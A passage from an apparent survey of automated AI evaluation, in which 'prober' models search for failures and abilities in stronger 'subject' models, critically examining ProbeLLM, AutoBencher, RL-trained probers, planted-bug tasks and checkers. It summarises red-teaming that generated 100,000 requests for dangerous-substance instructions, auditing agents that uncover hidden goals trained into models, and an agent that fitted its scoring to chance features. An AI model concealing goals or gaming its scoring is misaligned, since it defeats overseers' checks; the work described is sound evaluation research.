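Suppose M is 50, one branch has produced 12 failures in 20 tests, and another has produced 1 failure in 4. With β = 1, the first branch scores 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04 and the second scores 0.25 + 0.99 = 1.24, so the program tries the second. With β = 0.5, the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.74, so the program tries the first.

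The prober then writes a new test and uses web search or Python code to establish the reference answer. The subject answers, and a judge (GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025) compares its answer with the reference. The program then updates N and E along the whole path. Each subject gets 100 rounds for each of five starting benchmarks, or 500 in all.

Finally, the program groups the failures. Grouping by the text of the questions would mostly sort them by topic, so GPT-5.2 first describes what went wrong in each failure. The program embeds each question together with its description, then clusters the failures that lie in dense regions and sets aside the rest. For each cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and some borderline ones, the latter paired with similar questions that the subject answered correctly. It then writes a description of the weakness. One cluster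 consists of database designs that store an author's name in two places, so that a later change to one copy leaves the other out of date.

The selection formula does not quite match the purpose of the search. Huang, Jiang and colleagues want many distinct kinds of failure with enough examples of each, so they define the goal as a total in which each kind counts only up to a cap. With a cap of 10, forty variants of one failure score 10, while ten examples each of four kinds score 40. The selection formula counts every failure equally, so it gives both sets the same credit. Breadth therefore depends on the size of the bonus and on whether the prober can think of a different topic when the Macro tree requires one.

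### ProbeLLM's clusters and the strength of its probers

For four subjects, Huang, Jiang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM's clusters of failures with those from the existing benchmarks. The number of failures in each set of clusters is the number of clusters multiplied by their average size.

| Subject | Clusters from benchmarks (failures) | Clusters from ProbeLLM (failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (241) | 19 (239) |
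| Ministral-14B | 6 (150) | 18 (191) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (228) | 11 (149) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (121) | 10 (108) |

More failures alone cannot explain the difference in clusters, because the number of failures was nearly equal for Llama-3.1-8B, and for two of the other subjects ProbeLLM got more clusters from fewer failures. The trees may not explain it either, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Each benchmark has a fixed format and subject matter, which brings its failures closer together in the embedding, whereas GPT-5.2 could write about anything.

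A control for the number of questions would have GPT-5.2 write 500 questions with the same tools but without the trees. The paper's two rival methods don't provide this control because they differ from ProbeLLM in much more than the trees. With GPT-5.2 as the prober and Llama-3.1-8B as the subject, error rates were 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM, 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, which writes harder questions about recurring weaknesses, and 35% to 46% for PAIR, which rewrites single questions.

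Across twelve subjects, those with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang, Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of clusters reflects the diversity of a model's failures. But each subject had the same number of tests, so those with higher error rates had more failures to sort, and more failures tend to form more clusters.

GPT-5.2 is far stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, so we can't tell from these results what search does for a weak prober. An appendix covers runs with two probers weaker than GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded errors on 32% of its tests of GPT-5.2, in 10 clusters. Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model than Claude, recorded errors on 46%, also in 10 clusters. It also recorded more errors than Claude on the other three subjects. Huang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that stronger probers expose richer failures, but these figures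 suggest the opposite.

Llama-3.3-70B may be unusually good at writing hard questions, but it may also have written more wrong answer keys. If GPT-5.2's true error rate was 32% in both runs, wrong keys in about a fifth of Llama's tests would raise the recorded rate to 46%. Five human annotators judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct, but the paper doesn't break that figure down by prober. If 6.4% of the keys in Claude's run were wrong, they could account for a fifth of the errors recorded in that run.

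### Choosing from a map of abilities

Search can also use past results to predict the subject's scores on untried tests. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's o4-mini list 78 mathematical abilities, such as solving differential equations, and write about 109 tasks for each. An embedding model turned each ability's description into a point on a two-dimensional map, with related abilities close together. The researchers then fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the subject's score at any point from its scores at nearby points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

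The program starts with the scores for two abilities chosen at random. It then picks the next ability to test, adds the result and recalculates the map. One rule picks the ability with the most uncertain prediction. Another picks the ability whose result should most reduce the average uncertainty across the map. In a trial with OpenAI's o3-mini, a subject of roughly the prober's strength, the program chose from half the abilities and predicted scores on the other half. The two rules reduced prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

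This procedure is called *active learning*, and it can save a lot of testing when the list is long. As tested, though, it can only find abilities already on the list, because o4-mini wrote all 78 entries before the search began. Afkanpour and colleagues propose a later version that would turn empty points on the map into descriptions of new abilities, so the search could go beyond the list.

Past scores also influence this search less than one might expect. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty at a point depends on which points have been tested, not on their scores. If o3-mini did unusually well on one ability, neither rule would respond by sending more tests to that neighbourhood. The rules spread tests over the map, which is sensible for estimating an average. To look for strengths, Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a rule that adds the uncertainty to the predicted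 score, much like ProbeLLM's formula. Even then, the Gaussian process assumes that neighbouring abilities have similar scores, so it smooths away an isolated ability.

ProEval, the Google DeepMind system, uses a rule of this kind to look for failures. Huang, Zeng and colleagues base its first predictions on earlier models' results, which indicate which questions models tend to fail together. To avoid finding only one kind of failure, ProEval creates new tests by first choosing a topic and then having a language model write something harder than known difficult examples. The researchers report estimating the true average score to within one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods needed.

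But this works only if the new subject resembles the old ones. ProEval gives no estimate if it has fewer than three similar models to learn from, which may well be the case for a subject with abilities that no earlier model had.

### Training the prober on its own results

The methods so far leave the prober unchanged. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a prober by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The prober wrote questions about 1,000 photographs to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A larger model checked both the questions and the answers.

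The prober received no reward for a valid question that the subject answered correctly, and it was penalized for an invalid question. When the subject answered a valid question wrongly, the prober received a reward proportional to the sum of two scores. The first was 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same image. The second was 1/(1 + c), where c was the number of recorded questions that began with the same two words. A new opening gave a second score of 1, and an opening the prober had already used nine times gave 0.1.

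In the main experiment, one small model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, was both prober and subject. Jain and colleagues removed the two variety scores to see what the scores contributed. They measured the share of valid questions the subject got wrong and the number of distinct skills the questions required, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object.

| Prober | Failure rate | Skills tested |
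|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
| Trained without variety scores | 66.7% | 108 |
| Trained with the first score only | 56.5% | 118 |
| Trained with both scores | 47.6% | 126 |

Training the prober on failures alone doubled the failure rate but added no breadth. The prober had learned to repeat a few types of question, such as "How many…". Anyone choosing by failure rate would have picked the version that explored least. When trained with both variety scores, the prober produced fewer failures but tested 17 more skills than the untrained prober. Some groups of skills, such as detecting anomalies, became common only late in training, after the prober had exhausted easier weaknesses.

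The trained probers tested 11 skills that none of the alternatives did, whether untrained or trained another way. The average failure rate on those skills was about 50%. The trained probers missed 6 skills that the alternatives tested, on which the average failure rate was about 28%.

Two details make these counts less certain. A skill counted as found only if more than 20 questions called for it, so a "missed" skill may have come up several times. Jain and colleagues also found that the automatic verdicts on failures matched those of human raters only 75% of the time.

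The number of skills also grew with the number of questions. When the prober wrote two questions about each image during training instead of one, the count rose from 78 to 126, and with four questions it reached 137. Part of this increase comes from the 20-question threshold, since more skills pass it when there are more questions. Even so, going from one question to two added 48 skills, far more than the 17 gained by training.

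Another version, trained first on questions from existing benchmarks and then with reinforcement learning, reached a failure rate of 50.7%. Its questions were by far the most varied in meaning, as measured by their embeddings, but they covered only 109 skills, the same number as the untrained prober's.

Jain and colleagues also set weaker probers against stronger subjects. Against a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter prober produced a lower failure rate than a 7-billion-parameter prober (29.4% against 39.0%) but tested more skills (116 against 104). However, neither prober had to know the right answers, because a much larger model judged the subject's answers during training and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged them afterwards.

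### What repetition and pooling buy

Without any direction, a prober can still write more questions from the same instructions and hope that one works. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each of several dangerous substances, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. The subjects were models of similar or lower ability, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. For each request, the researchers measured the probability that the subject would give a particular harmful answer, which is often tiny but greater than zero.

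The highest probability among n requests grows in a regular way. If p is that highest probability, then approximately

−ln p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to a small sample. Suppose the most effective of 100 requests succeeds once in a million attempts, and k is 0.1. The most effective of 10,000 should then succeed about once in 6,000 attempts, and the most effective of a million about once in 240. Each hundredfold increase in volume still helps, but a prober would need an enormous number of requests to find one that works reliably. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

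More attempts can also make up for a weaker prober. Jones and colleagues compared requests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with requests written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same budget. In one example, Sonnet's requests were better and improved faster as their number grew, but Haiku wrote ten times as many, and one of them was more effective than any of Sonnet's.

The researchers had named all of these behaviours in advance. Repetition gave them a better request for the same substance, but no number of requests about chlorine gas would have revealed an unrelated behaviour. One success in 6,000 attempts also wouldn't count as discovering an ability that the prober lacks. The same method should still help when a subject has an ability that it shows only when asked in the right way.

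*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that make a chosen behaviour appear more often, because sampling enough responses becomes impractical when the behaviour is very rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches in stages for prompts that make a model write at excessive length or repeat itself endlessly. Each stage concentrates on roughly the most extreme tenth of the previous one, so it takes six stages to reach a one-in-a-million response. Plain sampling would need about a million attempts on average.

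The saving depends on a score that rises gradually. A response can be somewhat too long before it is absurdly long, so the rising score can guide the search. Many abilities have no such gradual score, because a subject's wrong proofs may all look equally wrong until it is given the one kind of theorem it can prove.

A prober can also repeat a whole investigation and combine the findings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes an agent that questions a subject and analyses data to uncover a hidden goal that researchers trained into the subject. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, a single investigation identified the cause of the subject's behaviour 10% to 13% of the time, while a "super-agent" that combined the findings of several succeeded 42% of the time.

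The improvement could come from running more investigations rather than from combining their evidence. If each investigation succeeds 13% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time. The super-agent would then only have to recognise the correct report. That ability is still useful, because a developer with four conflicting reports needs some way to choose between them.

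Parallel runs also have an advantage over one long run, because each fresh start gives the prober another first idea. TAO Daily's *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit models for safety* reports that a single agent tended to fixate on its first idea and neglect other leads, and a longer investigation could pursue the same mistake for longer. Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with a subject in parallel and, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

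### When search widens discovery

Search helps most with subjects that the prober knows about but seldom brings up. Suppose an unaided prober asks about a certain branch of chemistry once in 10,000 tests. If past results raise that chance to one in 100, the prober needs 100 tests on average to reach the subject instead of 10,000, which makes a find possible within a realistic budget. Search does not help with a branch that the prober has never heard of.

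AutoBencher's harder topics and the skills that Jain and colleagues' prober reached late in training fit this account. Both methods steered the prober away from what it had already done. AutoBencher showed it the topics that had proved easy, and Jain and colleagues rewarded it less for familiar questions. When the prober was rewarded only for failures, the easiest way to earn more reward was to repeat a known failure with small changes. ProbeLLM's Micro tree is designed to do this. Such variants can show that a failure is systematic and where it stops, but they add evidence about a known failure rather than revealing a new one. Stochastic Error Ascent may also keep finding variants of known failures, because it looks for new errors among documents similar to those behind earlier ones.

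A developer can tell the two effects apart by checking where new finds come from. If most of them branch off from earlier failures and require the same skills, the search is producing more examples of what it has already found.

Another problem for anyone looking for abilities is that AutoBencher, ProbeLLM and the trained prober all steer towards failures, and so away from topics where the subject does well. An ability beyond the prober would appear on AutoBencher's list as a topic with high accuracy, and the prober would move on to other topics. Favouring high accuracy instead would fill the list with trivial tasks. A better search would give the same tasks to the prober and steer towards those that the subject passes and the prober fails, but it would need to know which answers are right.

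### Why search cannot supply the answer key

A search that favours difficult questions tends to collect wrong answer keys and can make a strength look like a weakness. On one topic, the prober's keys might be right 95% of the time and the subject might answer 80% of questions correctly. On another, the keys might be right only 60% of the time, while the subject is right 95% of the time. If the subject never matches a wrong key, its recorded failure rate is 24% on the first topic and 43% on the second.

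ProbeLLM's formula would send more tests to the second topic, and AutoBencher's list would encourage GPT-4 to do the same. The search would focus on a subject where the tested model is far better than its tester and report a serious weakness there. Longer searches would make the report look more convincing, because they would produce many closely related failures that are easy to reproduce.

Asking the prober the same question many times and taking its most common answer would remove some occasional mistakes. But if the prober has learned something false, it will usually repeat the same wrong answer, so even 100 attempts won't correct it. A Gaussian process won't correct it either, because it treats the wrong scores as observations and uses them to predict scores for neighbouring abilities.

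The small probers that Jain and colleagues trained could challenge larger subjects because a stronger model judged the answers. When the subject is the strongest model available, the correct answer has to come from another source, such as a document, a calculation or an expert.

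## Giving the prober documents, code and automatic checkers

A prober that works from memory has to know the answers to its own questions. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues argue that this limits how hard the questions can be, which makes them useless for testing a stronger model. The prober's answer keys may also be wrong, because language models sometimes invent facts. AutoBencher addresses these problems by giving the prober privileged information, meaning information that the subject cannot consult.

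### Articles, translation and Python

For factual topics, AutoBencher searches Wikipedia for relevant articles, and GPT-4 writes questions and answers from them. Each question has to make sense without the article, and the article has to support the answer. For other languages, GPT-4 writes the question and answer in English, where models tend to reason better, and a translation model translates both. For mathematics, GPT-4 writes each question with a Python program whose output becomes the answer key. The model being tested has neither the articles nor Python. ProbeLLM's prober similarly gets its reference answers from web search and code.

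Copying a date from an article is easier than remembering it, and calling a mathematics library is easier than doing a long calculation unaided. Translation gives the prober less of an advantage, because a strong subject may know the language better than the translator. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues warn that AutoBencher cannot reliably test languages that its translator translates badly.

Human reviewers found errors in 5% of the answer keys, compared with 1% to 5% in human-written benchmarks. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. PhD students in computer science checked the mathematics answers. Crowd workers checked the other answers against the Wikipedia articles, so they would not have caught a mistake in an article.

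ChatGPT answered about 60% of AutoBencher's questions correctly, compared with over 97% on LM-Examiner, an earlier dataset of questions that a model wrote from memory. The documents may not explain the whole difference, because AutoBencher also searches for topics that the tested models do badly on.

An experiment in economics gives a better idea of what the documents contribute. When GPT-4 wrote questions without the articles, Claude 3 Opus and a later version of GPT-4 Turbo answered all of them correctly, and the median model answered 95% correctly. When GPT-4 had the articles, the best model's accuracy was 68%, and wrong answer keys could explain only about a tenth of that model's errors. This fits the claimed ceiling, since GPT-4 needed the articles to write questions that its own successor got wrong.

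The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the tested models had to answer without writing out any working. The best model got 51% of AutoBencher's questions wrong, compared with 39% on existing datasets. But a model that fails these questions, such as finding the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin, may do much better when it can work through them.

GPT-4 was about as strong as the best subjects in these experiments, and Li, Kaiyom and colleagues measured the subjects' wrong answers. A right answer would show that the subject remembers something GPT-4 had to look up. That may technically count as discovering an ability the prober lacks, but it is usually a very small one.

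### Searching an encyclopedia for errors

AutoBencher takes its answers from documents but uses past scores to guide its search. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses documents for both. Its method, Stochastic Error Ascent, searches 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for ones the subject knows little about.

It starts with 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, giving 25 questions per paragraph, and the subject answers without seeing the text. A paragraph counts as a source of errors if the subject gets more than half of its questions wrong. The program then finds the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source, first by comparing article summaries and then by comparing paragraphs within the closest articles. It picks 40 of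 the results at random for the next round. It also tracks which paragraphs led to which, and drops any source that led to paragraphs whose questions were too easy. Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 to write.

Song and colleagues report that Stochastic Error Ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery on the same budget. However, they counted error-prone paragraphs for their own method and failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. Stochastic Error Ascent also looks for paragraphs that resemble earlier errors, while Automated Capability Discovery rejects tasks that resemble earlier ones. If the subject model doesn't know the results of a minor football league, Stochastic Error Ascent could record a separate error for every season, while Automated Capability Discovery would probably reject the second task about the league.

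Automated Capability Discovery also uses much of its budget on tasks that the subject can do, because it looks for abilities as well as failures. Every error that Stochastic Error Ascent finds is a failure to recall a fact. The figure of 40.7 is therefore very weak evidence of which method would discover more kinds of failure, let alone more abilities.

The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer, because both methods generated the same number of questions from Wikipedia. The mean error rate was 0.38 on questions from Stochastic Error Ascent and 0.30 on those from AutoBencher. The largest difference that Song and colleagues describe was for DeepSeek-V3, whose error rates were 0.42 and 0.26 respectively.

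For four of the subjects, they also replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones to control for the amount of testing. The error rate barely rose over the run with random paragraphs, but it kept climbing with retrieved ones. Retrieval therefore found errors faster than more testing alone would have. We can't tell from the error rate whether retrieval also made the search narrower.

Five college students checked 1,000 of the questions against the paragraphs and found no wrong answers. GPT-4o can evidently copy facts accurately, but the check didn't measure whether the facts were worth asking about.

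### Subjects the prober has never heard of

Documents could also introduce the prober to new subjects. AutoBencher makes limited use of this, because GPT-4 names the topics from memory before the program fetches any articles. Giving the prober a search engine may not be enough. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that when models searched for answers to difficult questions, more than half of their queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had read, and the share rose as the search went on. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time. These models were answering questions, not writing tests, but a prober that chooses its own search terms could easily behave the same way.

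Starting from a document that someone else has chosen is more reliable. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split a document into sections and have a model list the topics in each, then write one question per topic with an answer and a justification. From a passage on the Seven Years' War, for example, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a question about the year in which French naval deployments had defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The passage gives the answer, 1757, which the subject has to recall without seeing the passage.

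Thirteen models wrote questions this way, and Llama-4-Maverick rated the correctness of their answers from 1 to 10. The larger models scored above 9.5, and the smaller ones scored noticeably lower even though the answers were available to them. The scores may be somewhat generous because Llama-4-Maverick was also one of the question writers.

A mixed set of questions from several of the models ranked subjects in much the same order as human-written questions about the same passages (rank correlation 0.91). This is good evidence that the questions are sound, but it also means that they added little to what the human questions had already shown about the subjects. The method is more useful for material that existing benchmarks do not cover. Majurski and Matuszek also tried it on three recent documents, two of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

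### Grading with a reference solution

Documents can also help a prober judge the subject's answers. In *Graders should cheat* (2025), Zhou, Arnold and colleagues gave model judges information that the subjects did not have, such as worked solutions or guidelines for particular types of question. The judges compared pairs of answers, and the researchers measured how well the judges' preferences matched those of humans.

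On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such comparisons, guidelines raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost matching the larger model without guidelines. Zhou and colleagues derived some of the guidelines from rated answers in RewardBench itself, so the guidelines may suit this benchmark unusually well.

The closest test of judging across a gap in strength used 148 Olympiad mathematics problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10%. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions from three leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts correlated with the experts' at 0.34 without reference solutions and 0.71 with them. Two much smaller judges, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better with reference solutions than any judge did without them. A simple program that checked only the final answers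 reached a correlation of 0.60, higher than most of the models reached even with reference solutions.

Weaker models can therefore grade work they could not have produced if someone has already solved the problem, but some of their biases remain. Each of the 136 pairs included a solution by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the most accurate judge. In a separate test on questions about images, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes that each bias could explain. With privileged information, the share fell from 73% to 64% for favouring longer answers and from 20% to 9% for favouring certain formatting. The share for favouring its own answers stayed about the same, at 43% without the information and 46% with it.

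A judge that has learned something false may also overrule the reference, as *Judging Against the Reference* found. A correct solution may use a method that the reference does not mention, so a judge that only checks for similarity to the reference could reject it.

Reference solutions can also be turned into hints. Zhou and colleagues had a model break each solution into three hints, which they gave to the subjects one at a time. On problems that Gemini's models had almost always failed, accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% with all three hints. A subject that needs one hint is closer to solving the problem than one that needs three, so the number of hints needed gives a search some of the gradual feedback that pass or fail lacks.

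### Building a task from its answer

If no document contains a suitable problem and solution, the prober can start with the answer and build the problem around it. Suppose it multiplies the prime numbers 7,919 and 104,729 to get 829,348,951, then gives the subject only the product and asks for the two factors. A person with a pencil can do the multiplication in a few minutes, but finding the factors by trying primes in order means testing 999 smaller primes before reaching 7,919. Checking the subject's answer takes one more multiplication. As the primes get longer, the difficulty of factoring grows much faster than the difficulty of multiplying.

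Because the prober began with a solution, the task must be solvable, unlike GPT-4o's task about a solid that did not exist. But factoring is a narrow skill, and a prober needs similar shortcuts in areas people care about.

Software offers one, because breaking a program is often easier than repairing it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues had a single model plant bugs in real software projects and then try to fix them. The model first works out how to run a project's tests. It then removes part of the code or reverses an old improvement, and weakens the tests so they no longer detect the damage.

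An automatic checker confirms that the tests passed on the original code, that enough of them fail on the damaged code, and that the weakened tests hide some of the failures. If the bug involves several files, the checker also confirms that each file contributes to it, meaning that restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass.

The model then attempts the repair, with the missing tests as its only description of what the code should do. The program deletes the project's history so that the model cannot look up the original code, and restores the original test files before scoring so that editing them does not help. A repair succeeds if all the tests pass.

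When Wei and colleagues asked the model for bugs without further guidance, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code produced harder tasks. Even when problems are easy to create, the prober therefore needs some idea of which changes will be hard to undo.

They used the bugs to train the model, not to find out what it could do, and the reward reflects this. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, a valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s when s is strictly between 0 and 1, so a bug that the model fixes one time in ten earns 0.82. If the model never fixes the bug or always does, the reward is −0.8. A prober looking for abilities beyond its own should instead favor the bugs it never fixes and give them to a stronger subject.

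Question writers can also start from the answer when testing models that search the web. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions made this way. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's human writers each started with a known fact and added conditions until no other answer fitted. They checked that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they made the question harder. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) did much the same in Chinese, combining conditions such as time, place and category. A model could also follow this procedure. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues point out that browsing until you find an interesting fact is easier than searching for a particular one.

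But a search question can be difficult without testing search. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, with no access to the web, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions in at least one of four attempts. When the same model could search a collection from which the researchers had removed the supporting documents, it answered only 8%. The model apparently got many of its correct answers from memory and used search to confirm a guess.

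The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without searching, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort for each set, so the new questions were probably not much harder in themselves.

A search question also needs a unique answer, which is hard to guarantee because the writer cannot check every person or event against the question's conditions. *LiveBrowseComp*'s reviewers had several models suggest rival answers and then checked each one by hand. Without this step, a subject that found a second valid answer would be marked wrong. Factoring problems avoid this problem because the checker can test whatever numbers the subject returns.

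### Recognising a success the prober could not achieve

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on what happens when a prober plants bugs that it may be unable to fix. The researchers trained the prober to plant bugs, and a second model tried to repair them. Both models started as copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model for programming, so the repair model's results give a reasonable idea of what the prober could have fixed.

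The prober begins with working code and a set of tests that the code passes. It introduces a bug that makes certain tests fail while the others still pass. A repair must exist, because the original code passes every test. The repair model then tries to fix the bug four times, and an automatic checker runs the tests after each attempt. On 47 of 63 bugs, all four attempts failed.

A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B, then had four attempts at each of those 47 bugs, with the same tools and limit on effort. It fixed 17 at least once and 9 at least twice. The checker accepted a repair only if the broken tests passed again and nothing else stopped working, so the prober did not have to read or understand the repair. A model judge as strong as the prober might have rejected an unfamiliar fix, but the test results did not depend on which model wrote it.

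Some of the 17 bugs may have been within the prober's ability. A model that fixes a bug in 20% of its attempts will fail four times in a row 41% of the time. After Liang and colleagues briefly trained the repair model on the stronger model's solutions, it could sometimes fix three of the five previously failed bugs they tested, so those three may have been only slightly out of reach. The stronger model's successes are uncertain too, since one repair in four attempts is hardly reliable. Showing that the stronger model can fix a bug the prober can't would take many more attempts by both models on the most promising bugs.

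The 17 successes are also tasks rather than separate abilities, and they may all depend on the same skill, such as keeping track of how several files fit together. The experiment shows that a prober can recognise work that a model like itself fails to produce, the step a weak judge is most likely to get wrong. But someone still has to study the repaired bugs to work out what the stronger model could do that the weaker one could not.

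### Problems that nobody has solved

A prober can also use problems whose answers nobody knows, as long as a program can check a proposed solution. For example, it could ask for a sorting network that sorts any list of 13 items in fewer steps than the best one known. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two items in a list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A program can check a proposed network by counting its steps and running it on all 8,192 lists of 13 zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these will sort every list of 13 items.

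If the subject succeeds, it has done something that no one, including the prober, had done before. But we learn very little from a failure, because a shorter network may not exist. When the answer is planted, we know a solution exists, so a failure shows that the subject missed it.

Most unsolved questions have no such checker. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites, covering subjects from mathematics to science fiction. Rules about age, views and votes reduced these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that looked vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively, leaving 7,685, from which human reviewers chose the final set.

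Without an answer key, Nie and colleagues needed model judges that could at least rule out bad answers. They tested the judges on difficult exam questions that did have known answers, and found that models were better at checking answers than at producing them. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged 65% of other models' answers correctly. This comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because most of the answers were wrong and a judge can score well by rejecting nearly all of them.

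Among 500 of these answers, about 65 were correct, so a judge that rejected all 500 would have been right 87% of the time. The most precise judge, which combined repeated checks by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85% of the time. It accepted about 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers. Anyone relying on it to discover abilities would have missed three-quarters of the correct answers.

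The automatic judges approved 144 answers to the unsolved questions. People were able to check 91 of them and found 10 correct, including 6 in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist, which the judges failed to detect. The 10 correct answers are good candidates for discoveries beyond the prober's own ability, although some of the questions may already have been answered elsewhere. Human experts were needed to identify the correct answers because the judges had approved far more wrong answers than right ones.

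Checking can be much more reliable in mathematics. Nie and colleagues mention *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Someone first states the theorem precisely in Lean. The subject then writes a proof, and a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. The prober can run this program even if it could not have found or followed the proof itself. Open problems in mathematics can therefore test a subject far stronger than the prober, as long as the prober states the theorem correctly.

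### What automatic checks leave out

A checker tests only what its writer specified. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a prober states a theorem about differences using natural numbers instead of integers, a subject may prove the statement without proving the theorem the prober intended. A software repair can likewise pass every test and still contain a security flaw, so Liang and colleagues recommend that a human review the code before anyone uses it.

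If the prober also writes the checker, the checker can share the prober's limits. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, gave five AI agents 16 hours each to write about 50 short tasks and a program to score them. The tasks were meant to rank ten models in the same order as a much more expensive coding benchmark. The agents could test seven of the models while they worked, and the researchers kept the other three hidden. Each agent did this for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

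The ten sets of tasks put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the right order, and five of them got less than half right, while random guessing would get about half. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the models it could test on SWE-bench Verified, but only 14% of pairs that included a hidden model. The hidden models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the strongest in the study. Other agents did better on the hidden models than on the ones they could test, and with only ten models the percentages are rough. Still, a prober most needs a scoring program for new models, and one that works well on familiar models can fail badly on them.

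Another agent, running GLM-5.2, combined several ways of scoring and adjusted their weights until its ranking agreed with the SWE-bench ranking on 75% of the visible pairs. When the researchers collected fresh answers from the same models, agreement fell to 55%. The agent had apparently fitted its scoring to chance features of the first set of answers. A test suite that comes with a real software project is less vulnerable to this, because its writers didn't write it to suit any particular model.

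A different weakness of documents is that they make it easy to raise difficulty by asking about obscure details. AutoBencher restricts its topics to Wikipedia articles with at least 500,000 views, but this doesn't prevent obscure questions about popular topics. The article on the Permian extinction had 1.6 million views, and one of GPT-4's questions about it was on the ratio of carbon isotopes in buried organic matter, with the expected answer "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". A model may understand the extinction very well and still get this wrong, or may get it right only because it has a good memory. Thousands of such questions would add tests without revealing a new ability.

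Many dangerous abilities have no safe automatic check. For example, someone would have to follow a model's instructions for making a pathogen to confirm that they work. In its safety tests, AutoBencher uses no privileged information and records only whether the subject refuses a harmful request. One request, supposedly for a film scene, was for a way to disable a car's engine with a chemical reaction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested putting sugar or water in the fuel tank, which counted as a failure. Sugar does not dissolve in petrol, so part of the advice might not work. The test measures whether a model is willing to help, so a model could fail it badly without being able to cause harm.

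Evaluators can instead test related skills, such as knowledge of laboratory methods or the ability to carry out a harmless version of the procedure. Some computer security abilities are easier to check directly, because a program can confirm that a model has exploited a planted flaw on an isolated computer. In biology and chemistry, success on a harmless substitute does not show that the model could complete the dangerous task, and failure may only mean that the substitute required a different skill.

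## Building harder tasks from ones the prober can check

A prober can plant an answer only where problems are much easier to create than to solve. Elsewhere, it can build a harder task by joining simpler ones whose answers it already knows. Suppose a prober gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. If it attempts all ten in a single run, it will make no mistakes only 35% of the time. But it can work on the steps separately, check each result with a program, and use the results to build an answer key for the whole task. It can then give a stronger subject a task that the prober itself would usually fail.

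### Joining two questions

The prober starts with a list of skills, or of tasks it has already solved and checked. It chooses two or more, uses the answer to each as an input to the next, and computes the final answer from the parts. It then has to confirm that the subject can't reach that answer without doing every part.

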